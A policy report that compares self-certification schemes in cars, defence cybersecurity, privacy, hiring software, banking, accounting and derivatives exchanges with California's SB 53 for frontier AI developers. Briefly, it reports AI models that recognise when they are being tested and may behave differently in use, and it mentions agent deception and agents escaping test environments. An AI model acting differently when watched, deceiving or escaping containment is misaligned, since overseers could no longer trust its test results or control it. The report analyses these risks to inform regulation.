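Attorneys general would have much less to do if companies nearly always certified themselves truthfully. Researchers and government auditors have checked whether companies do so in several industries. They tend to study schemes they suspect are failing, so the published results are probably worse than those of the average scheme.

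A company can also file a false certificate without lying. It may have made a mistake, or decided that the rule didn't apply to it.

### Car safety standards

American car standards are the best-known case of self-certification that works. They set specific, testable limits, such as how far the steering column may move towards the driver in a 30 mph crash, so NHTSA can repeat the tests on cars it buys. If a car fails, the manufacturer has to recall it and fix it for free.

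Charles Kahane of NHTSA, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2015), estimated that seat belts, airbags and similar technologies saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Carmakers would have adopted some of these technologies without a rule, so the standards account for only part of that number. But the gain would be hard to explain if carmakers often certified cars that failed the tests. There is no good estimate of how often they do, partly because NHTSA doesn't randomly select the cars it tests.

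The serious failures have mostly involved things that only the manufacturer knew. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Its engineers knew about the problem by 2005, but the company didn't begin a recall until February 2014. A compensation fund later linked 124 deaths to the switch. NHTSA staff had twice considered investigating and decided against it. A lawsuit by the family of a woman who died in one of the cars exposed the problem, when an engineer they hired found that the switch's design had changed but its part number hadn't. NHTSA imposed the maximum penalty then available, $35 million, or about two hours of the company's revenue.

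Carmakers have to tell NHTSA about claims that their vehicles killed or injured someone, and Honda failed to report 1,729 of them between 2003 and 2014. It blamed data-entry and programming errors, and an overly narrow reading of which claims it had to report. It paid $70 million in penalties in 2015.

SB 53's incident reports depend on the developer in the same way. The law has no equivalent of the tests that make car certificates trustworthy, because a developer's framework needn't contain a test that anyone else could repeat.

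### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen's diesel cars won approval under a stricter system than self-certification. A carmaker can't sell a car in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions. The agency relies mostly on the manufacturer's own tests, though it repeats some of them in its laboratory.

Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The car ran its pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. The EPA's own tests couldn't catch this because they followed the same routine as the company's.

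The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on real roads. In 2014, they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's air regulator kept testing and found that the update hadn't fixed them. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. It had been selling the cars for about six years, and about 11 million worldwide had the cheating software.

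Pre-approval failed to detect Volkswagen's fraud, but it gave regulators the leverage to end it. Although Volkswagen could argue about test results for a year, it needed a new model to sell, which required the regulators' approval.

Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise a test, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. A developer could therefore certify honestly that its model had passed a safety test and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use. Once the developer releases the model, independent researchers can look for differences between its behaviour in tests and in use, much as engineers did by testing Volkswagen's cars on the road.

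### The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules

Defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data about weapons. Since 2016, Pentagon contracts have required them to protect it under a federal standard with 110 security requirements. A company bidding for a contract has to attest that it complies or will comply, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). A plan to implement the requirements is enough, so a company can attest before it meets them.

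*Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), by the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, assessed nine contractors from a sample of 26. It reported deficiencies at the nine, including weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities and poor protection of data on removable drives. Nine companies in a non-random sample can't show how common such problems were. The audit was more damning about the Pentagon itself, which had no process for verifying the controls and didn't always know which contractors held the information. By 2023 the inspector general had published five such audits, covering 29 contractors, and each found the same lack of verification.

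In a larger set of checks, a team of government experts had assessed 220 contractors by 2022. Three-quarters of them hadn't implemented the baseline controls, the team's director told README (*Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*). Those contractors may not have been typical either, but a failure rate that high is worrying even if the sample was badly skewed.

#### The delayed move to outside certification

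The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2019 to move contractors away from "self-attestation", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024). Phase 1 began six years later, on 10 November 2025, and requires contractors to assess themselves. Phase 2 was due to begin a year after that and would have required many of them to get certified by an accredited outside assessor, but the Pentagon suspended those requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

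Phase 2 did not begin on schedule. The Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026 and began a 60-day review, while keeping the self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of the defence industry. In September the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments. A task force had outlined some short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but Phase 2 was still suspended when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

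The cost argument has some merit. The Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one witness at the November hearing said his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000. He wanted the Pentagon to say more clearly which information needed protecting, so that fewer companies would have to pay, but he didn't want it to lower its standards.

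Frontier AI developers can't make the same complaint. Even the highest of these estimates is about 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. An audit of a frontier developer would presumably cost much more than these estimates, but the failure it might prevent would also cost much more.

#### What contractors say about themselves

Contractors don't always exaggerate how well they meet the standard. They report a score out of 110, and the average in a survey of 302 contractors in May 2026 was 51, so many were admitting that they fell well short. But only 65% of those surveyed were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells help with compliance, so it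 benefits if contractors feel unsure.

Of the contractors that had already gone through an outside assessment, 63% said they had passed at the first attempt, according to MeriTalk. That is much higher than the one in four that satisfied the government's experts a few years earlier. Companies that volunteer early are probably better prepared than most, but nearly all of them had also hired outside help before the assessment, so expecting a check may improve compliance as much as the check itself.

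The Pentagon's system has one strong protection that SB 53 lacks. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 per claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. In November 2026 two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they lacked required controls and filed inaccurate assessments, although the government didn't point to any particular cyberattack, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The alleged conduct began in 2018 and lasted more than six years, so the threat of a large payout evidently didn't get the companies to correct it quickly.

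Of these cases, this is probably the closest match to SB 53. A contractor's security, like a developer's protection of its model weights, is inside its own systems, so outsiders may learn that it was poor only after a theft. The Pentagon wrote the standard and could refuse to buy from a company that failed it, advantages that California lacks, but it still mostly didn't check whether contractors complied.

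### Privacy promises under Safe Harbor

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from Europe by joining Safe Harbor, a scheme that the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce had agreed on. A company certified each year that it followed seven privacy principles, and Commerce put the company on a public list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against a company whose claim was false.

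Galexia, an Australian consultancy, compared the list with companies' websites and privacy policies in *The US Safe Harbor – Fact or Fiction?* (2008). The list had 1,597 entries, but many were duplicates or had lapsed. Only 348 companies, about 22% of the entries, met the basic requirements of the enforcement principle, which included giving people an affordable way to resolve a dispute. Another 206 falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

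The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. That October it announced settlements with six more companies that had let their certification lapse but still claimed to be members. They promised not to make such false claims again and paid nothing, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. The FTC later brought dozens more cases against companies with lapsed certifications, as well as cases against Google and Facebook that included Safe Harbor allegations. The Google case, in 2011, was the first to allege a breach of the privacy principles themselves.

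The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance and not because of false certificates.

Galexia's count was based only on what companies showed the public. Nobody knows how many of the 348 companies handled data as they had promised, because checking would have required access to their systems. The FTC had the same difficulty, and most of its cases were about lapsed membership, which it could prove by looking up a date.

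SB 53 should handle that kind of failure better than Safe Harbor did, because a missing framework is easy to notice and the state can seek a penalty for a first violation. SB 53 is more like Safe Harbor in its reliance on promises about what a company does in private, and Safe Harbor produced very few cases over such promises.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer also has to publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

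The law requires an outside audit, but it leaves the employer to judge whether its software is covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if it replaces human judgment or outweighs the other factors in a decision. An employer that thinks its recruiters have the final say can decide it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit results from 18 employers and notices about hiring software from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, since an employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, might have decided its software was exempt, or might be ignoring the law. This ambiguity, which the paper calls "null compliance", would hamper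 a regulator as much as it hampered the students.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had done little to check whether companies were complying. The department waited for complaints and received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

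That last comparison suggests that a checker without technical skill can miss most violations. It also suggests that complaints are a poor way to detect them, since rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, because an audit that shows a gap between groups could help someone sue them for discrimination.

The biggest AI companies can't plausibly deny that SB 53 covers them. But the law leaves other questions of scope to the developer, such as whether a change to a framework is material or whether an agent's deception has materially increased catastrophic risk. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about scope, because OpenAI said its own safeguard didn't apply to that model.

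### What inspections add

Two studies from other industries help to separate the effect of a promise from the effect of someone checking it.

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept principles on pollution and safety, but for years no outsider checked whether they followed them, and the association didn't expel members that broke them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with others from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government. Members were dirtier than average for their industry and improved more slowly than non-members.

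Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by 69%, although they had also found that members' toxic pollution rose relative to that of similar plants. One explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, voluntary AI safety plans should work best against dangers that threaten the developer itself, such as the theft of its model weights, and less well against a biological attack by a customer, which would mostly harm strangers.

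The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. The study found no sign that inspections reduced sales or jobs, or made firms more likely to close.

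Both groups had to follow the same safety rules, so the difference came from the inspections. Because the companies were selected at random, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that regulators already suspected. The effect is worthwhile but modest, and it concerns ordinary injuries that a trained inspector knows how to prevent. An inspector could similarly check whether a developer had restricted access to its model weights. Nobody could run this experiment on AI catastrophes, because there are too few developers and too few catastrophes.

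### When self-certification works

The companies in these cases did badly where outsiders couldn't repeat their checks and the government rarely tried to do its own. Most of them probably weren't lying the way Volkswagen was.

| Scheme | Who decides whether it applies | Can outsiders repeat the check? | Routine government checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car standards | Government | Yes, by buying a car | Yes | Good on tested standards, worse on hidden defects |
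| US diesel emissions | Government | Yes, with road-testing equipment | Yes, but in a laboratory | One large fraud lasted about six years |
| Pentagon cybersecurity | Government, often unclearly | No | Few | Three-quarters of 220 contractors fell short |
| Safe Harbor | The company, by joining | Only for public claims | Almost none | 348 of 1,597 entries met basic requirements |
| Local Law 144 | Mostly the employer | Only for published audits | Almost none | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |
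| Responsible Care | The company, by joining | Partly, from emissions data | None | Less improvement on pollution, fewer accidents |
| SB 53 | The statute, by computing power and revenue | Only for published documents and released models | None | Too early to measure |

A repeatable test seems to matter most. It lets a regulator, a rival or a university catch a false certificate without the company's help, and the company knows this when it signs. SB 53 doesn't require such tests, but a developer could include them in its framework. California could encourage this by publishing a list of tests with known methods, though this would help only with dangers that somebody knows how to test for.

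The size of the penalty explains less than one might expect. Many Pentagon contractors fell short even though they faced triple damages, while the California firms improved after an inspection that usually led to a small fine, if any. If a company gains as much as the government loses, triple damages are enough to deter it only if it expects to be caught more than a third of the time. A contractor that had never been inspected had little reason to expect that.

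These cases don't rule out self-certification for AI, but they suggest that a public body, or an outsider with real access, needs to check some companies every year without waiting for a tip. There are so few frontier developers that the checker could visit all of them.

### AI developers' own record

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, so there is some direct evidence about how they behave. In July of that year, seven of them agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House, and nine others joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights.

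Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the company had published nothing showing how it protected its weights. It may still have protected them, and some companies had good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. The scores therefore measure whether outsiders could verify a company's promise, not whether the company kept it. Outsiders mostly couldn't verify promises about weight security.

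In a few cases, outsiders could tell whether an AI company had kept its commitments. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the responsible team's work, that the team never received anything close to that. Google had committed to reporting on significant new releases, but it published its first safety document on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Google described the early version as experimental. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish the framework within three months, but took about six.

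None of these lapses broke a safety statute, and two of them were delays. But they happened when the companies were under pressure to release products or wanted to use scarce computing power for other things, and those pressures have grown since. Google's explanation also partly resembles New York employers' treatment of Local Law 144, because Google kept its commitment only under its own interpretation of what the commitment covered.

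*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored 12 companies' plans against 65 criteria in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. Many of the criteria come from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best part of every rival's plan would have scored only about 50%. The evaluators work for SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and a different set of criteria might have produced higher scores.

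There seems to be no comparable public assessment yet of the frameworks that developers published under SB 53 in 2026, or of whether the developers followed them. The main public evidence is the unresolved dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and California's untested allegations that OpenAI broke its internal policies. The confidential summaries that developers send to the state might contain more evidence, but California's disaster agency has no duty to check them against what the companies did. The first regular evidence from people with access to company records will probably come from Illinois, where yearly compliance audits begin in 2028.

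## Do companies certify themselves truthfully? Financial regulation

Certificates in finance are easier to check afterwards than most certificates in other fields, because borrowers either repay or default and companies have to correct accounts that turn out to be wrong. Researchers can compare what a company reported with what happened, and see whether companies gave more favourable answers when they had more to gain.

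### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs the losses if borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Before 2007, German banks needed the same proportion of capital for almost any company loan. The international Basel II rules then let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own supervisor-approved models and hold less capital against safer loans.

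The formula, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, relies heavily on the bank's estimate of the probability that a borrower will default within a year. In simplified form:

*capital = (default rate in a very bad year − average default rate) × share of the loan lost in a default × adjustment for the loan's length*

The bank reports the average default rate, and the formula works out from it the rate to expect in the worst year in a thousand. Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a large company for two and a half years and would lose 40% of the money in a default. It could report a default probability of 1% or 0.5%:

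| | Bank reports 1% | Bank reports 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in a very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| After subtracting the average rate | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| After multiplying by the 40% loss | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Adjustment for the loan's length | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Required capital | €6.6 million | €5.0 million |

The lower estimate saves €1.6 million of capital, which would support about €33 million of further lending on the same terms. The outcome of one loan can't show which estimate was right, since a company with a 1% chance of default will almost certainly repay. Detecting a bias takes thousands of loans.

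#### German banks

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses data on thousands of loans from 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of the banks adopted their own models, but they accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank reported estimates for all these loans, though its capital depended on the estimates for only some of them.

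Some companies borrowed from two of these banks, one of which had moved its loan to the new system while the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year. The estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that did not.

From 2008 to 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the new system and 2.6% for their other loans. But the loans under the new system defaulted more often, at 2.1–3.0% a year compared with 1.9–2.6% for the others. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new system, an increase of 76%.

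The banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. Banks short of capital reported lower probabilities of default than other banks did for the same company.

This doesn't look like simple lying. Banks didn't suddenly lower their estimate for a loan when it moved to the new system, but the gap between estimates and defaults was larger for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues conclude that the new incentives made the models perform worse, and they don't allege fraud.

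The same could happen at an AI developer even if its staff report every test result honestly. If they know that a high score for dangerous capabilities would delay a release, they may gradually come to prefer tests that produce low scores. SB 53 lets the developer choose the test and decide what score is worrying.

The German models were biased even though supervisors had approved them and banks had to validate them every year. The central bank had also collected the estimates and defaults for each loan, which made it possible to find the bias later.

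#### Shared loans and trading losses

American evidence comes from large loans that several banks make together. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates that 15 banks reported for the same loans. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities, by as much as one percentage point, which could change the figure that determines required capital for a typical loan by 33%. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found that estimates varied a lot across nine American banks, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. Under-reporting may therefore have been less widespread than in Germany. Some American banks were still trying out the new system, so their estimates didn't yet affect how much capital they had to hold.

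Banks also estimate and report a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 days a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports by large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Losses exceeded the reported figure on an average of 0.09 days a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 days a quarter from 2007 to 2009, although the average for the whole period, 0.54, was close to the expected 0.63.

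Falling markets explain part of that rise, but a bank's own finances mattered too. When a bank's capital fell by a typical amount (one standard deviation), its losses exceeded its reported figure on 1.17 more days in the next quarter. The reports were therefore least reliable when banks were weak, which is when supervisors most need them.

A bank whose losses exceed the figure on five or more days in a year faces closer scrutiny from supervisors and may need more capital. Banks that had just crossed this threshold had almost five times as many such days in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues explain that a bank over the threshold has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less reason to be careful. AI penalties could have the same flaw if a developer already under investigation loses little by breaking its framework again.

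### Executives who sign for the accounts

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report, stating that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

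#### What a signature adds

That summer the SEC separately ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. If investors had learned anything new from these statements, share prices should have moved. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that prices didn't move. But Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006), found that the shares of 42 banking groups rose by 0.3–0.6% more than expected on the day they certified. Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so they may have learned more from a signature. If that is the reason, outsiders might also learn something from a signature at an AI developer, where they can see even less.

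Share prices can't show whether signing made executives more careful. The fraud at HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, suggests having to sign can affect executives. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, testified that he at first refused to sign in August 2002. He did sign, but went to prosecutors the following March. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, was the first to face trial for false certification under the act. He blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

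If a certificate covers only what the signatory knows, executives have an incentive not to find out about problems. Many companies now ask lower-level managers to sign for their own departments, which makes it harder to claim ignorance. At an AI developer, whoever ran the biosecurity tests could sign for them.

#### Companies without an auditor's attestation

The act also requires management to report each year on whether the company's financial controls work, and larger companies must have an auditor attest to the controls. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor requirement, and the SEC later exempted more companies with low revenue.

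*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates how many exempt companies wrongly reported good controls, based on the characteristics of companies with known control problems. Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But the study estimates that they lost $719 million in earnings by leaving problems unfixed, and that their share prices were slow to reflect another $935 million of bad news. These costs are much less certain than the savings because nobody observed the hidden problems directly.

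*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Peter Iliev, 2010) is less favourable to the rules. Iliev compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line in the first years, when those below it could delay complying. Companies that had to comply reported earnings more cautiously, but their audit fees rose sharply and their market value fell. Regulators made the audits less burdensome in 2007, so his results may overstate the later costs.

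Companies tend to judge themselves leniently. *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Bedard and Graham, 2011) found that auditors had detected about three-quarters of the unfixed internal control problems in its sample, and that companies tended to rate their problems as less serious than the auditors did.

### New York's annual cybersecurity certificate

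Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required the banks, insurers and other companies it licenses to protect their computer systems. Each year a company must certify to the department that it complied with the rule, which requires specific measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second check on top of a password).

The department has penalised several companies that certified compliance when they shouldn't have:

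| Company | Year of penalty | Amount | What led to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities | 2021 | $3 million | Four breaches, two of them unreported |
| First Unum and Paul Revere | 2021 | $1.8 million | Phishing attacks |
| Carnival | 2022 | $5 million | Four security incidents |
| Robinhood Crypto | 2022 | $30 million | An examination by the department |
| EyeMed | 2022 | $4.5 million | A phishing attack |

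The amounts also cover the security failures themselves and, for Robinhood, weak controls on money laundering, so they don't show what a false certificate costs by itself.

In four of these cases, the department looked closely only after intruders had got into the company's systems. A company with a false certificate and no known breach had a good chance of escaping notice unless examiners happened to visit. A routine examination in 2020, for example, uncovered a breach that the mortgage lender Residential Mortgage Services had never reported, and the company paid $1.5 million.

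The certificates were fairly easy to disprove once investigators checked them. Carnival, EyeMed, National Securities and First Unum had all failed to fully implement multi-factor authentication, and investigators can establish that without debating what good security means.

The department tightened the rule in 2023. The company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must now both sign, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years. A company that can't certify compliance must instead file an admission that lists the requirements it missed and a timetable for meeting them. This gives executives an honest alternative to a false certificate and gives the department a list of companies to check.

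### Exchanges that certify their own contracts

American derivatives exchanges sell contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Until 2000, an exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to list a new contract. It had to show that trading the contract would not be contrary to the public interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Congress then let exchanges certify that a contract complies with the law and list it without a review.

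An exchange must file its certificate by the start of the business day before trading begins, so the CFTC can have as little as one day to read it. An exchange that wants more certainty can ask for approval, which normally takes up to 45 days. The CFTC can suspend a listing while it takes action against the exchange for filing a false certificate.

In 2010, Congress gave the CFTC the power to ban some event contracts, which pay out if a specified event happens. The CFTC can ban a contract that involves crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. It has 90 days to decide after starting a review.

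#### The dispute over event contracts

This worked without much trouble while exchanges listed few event contracts. The Congressional Research Service reports that they listed an average of five new contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, but 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025. Trading on registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

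The exchange Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control Congress, and the CFTC banned them in 2023. The CFTC argued that buying one amounted to betting on an election. A federal court overturned the ban in 2024, ruling that the event itself had to involve gaming or crime, and an election doesn't. Under new leadership, the CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

Sports contracts showed that a review can be weak when it starts after the contracts are listed. In January 2025 the CFTC began reviewing another exchange's contracts on sports championships and asked the exchange to suspend trading, but the exchange refused. The Super Bowl took place during the review, and the CFTC never banned the contracts. By June 2026 the CFTC's new leadership had not started a review of any event contract.

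The number of listings also makes the certificates harder to check. In July 2026 CFTC staff warned exchanges about template certificates that cover many possible contracts at once, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026). Staff couldn't easily tell from these certificates whether the exchange had done the required analysis.

The states have meanwhile tried to apply their gambling laws. One federal appeals court sided with Kalshi against New Jersey in April 2026, and two others ruled for the states (Mondaq, *Dodd and Gensler Urge Supreme Court Review of Sports Event Contracts*). New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to take its case. According to *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026), Utah charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies in October, a day after the CFTC sued Utah to protect the company.

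The CFTC now wants to settle the question in the exchanges' favour. In October it proposed classifying sports contracts as swaps, a type of derivative it regulates, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi New Jersey Sports Contracts*. On 4 December it approved a final rule on when event contracts are against the public interest, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The June draft of that rule was fairly favourable to contracts on the results of sports events but unfavourable to those on injuries or referees' decisions.

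Kalshi was open about what its contracts were. It interpreted an unclear law in its own favour, a court agreed with it about election contracts, and the market grew large before anyone settled the question for sports contracts. An AI developer could gain from an ambiguous framework in the same way.

### The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks

In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise the largest American investment banks as whole groups. It already regulated their brokerage businesses but had no clear power over their parent companies. The European Union was about to require group-wide supervision of foreign firms, so the banks had a reason to accept. In return, they could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerages needed.

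Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined the programme. By the end of September 2008, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to rescue takeovers, Lehman was bankrupt, and the other two had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that month and said the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's authority.

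The SEC's inspector general found that Bear Stearns was meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. SEC staff had noticed its heavy exposure to mortgages and its high borrowing, but hadn't made it reduce either. A truthful certificate of compliance would therefore have given little assurance that the firm was sound.

Some of the banks had borrowed at least as heavily, relative to their capital, in 1998, before the 2004 change that critics often blame for letting them borrow too much. The mortgage crash also brought down banks under compulsory supervision, so a stronger programme might have failed too. Still, SEC staff inside the banks in its programme saw the danger. Evaluators embedded at AI developers that have promised to accept them could end up in the same position, able to see a problem but not to make the company fix it.

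### Signatures, records and inspectors in AI laws

Financial certificates were most informative to outsiders when a named person was accountable for them, the company left data that someone could check later, and a supervisor could investigate. Data mattered more than signatures in these cases. The data revealed the German banks' bias without anyone having to confess, but the signature at HealthSouth worked only because Smith already knew about the fraud.

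AI laws provide these features unevenly:

| Law | Named signatory | Records for later checks | Who can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Unredacted documents, for five years | Attorney general, by subpoena |
| New York RAISE Act | None for safety claims | Incident reports and quarterly risk summaries | A specialist office reads reports, and the attorney general can subpoena more |
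| Illinois SB 315 | None apparent for the developer | Full audit report, while the model is in use and for five more years | A private auditor every year |
| EU, general-purpose models | None | Technical documentation and reports on each model | Commission, which can test the model |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, on the declaration of conformity | Technical documentation, for ten years | National authorities |

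Europe's rules for high-risk systems are the only ones here with all three, but they mostly don't address catastrophes. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general. SB 53 has no such requirement, so if a framework turns out to be false, each executive can say that someone else was responsible for it.

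New York could probably fix this most easily, because its new AI office is in the department that runs the cybersecurity certificates. The office might be able to require two signatures by regulation and allow developers the same chance to admit what they missed.

Record-keeping is a bigger gap. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the full text of what it published, but not the test logs that would show whether the text was true. Frameworks also contain few predictions that events could prove wrong. A bank's estimate of its trading losses is useful to a supervisor because it can be checked against each day's actual losses. A developer could similarly state how often it expects its agents to escape their test environments, and report the actual number every quarter. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control would be much more informative if the company had said beforehand how many it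 expected.

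## Do auditors and approval agencies do better?

Companies that certify themselves often fail to meet the requirements, but an outside checker can miss the same problems. The company usually pays its auditor and usually supplies the data that an approval agency relies on. The best evidence on whether better incentives help comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

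Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and report to the factory and the regulator.

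The rules looked strict. Auditors needed qualified staff and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms for inaccurate reports.

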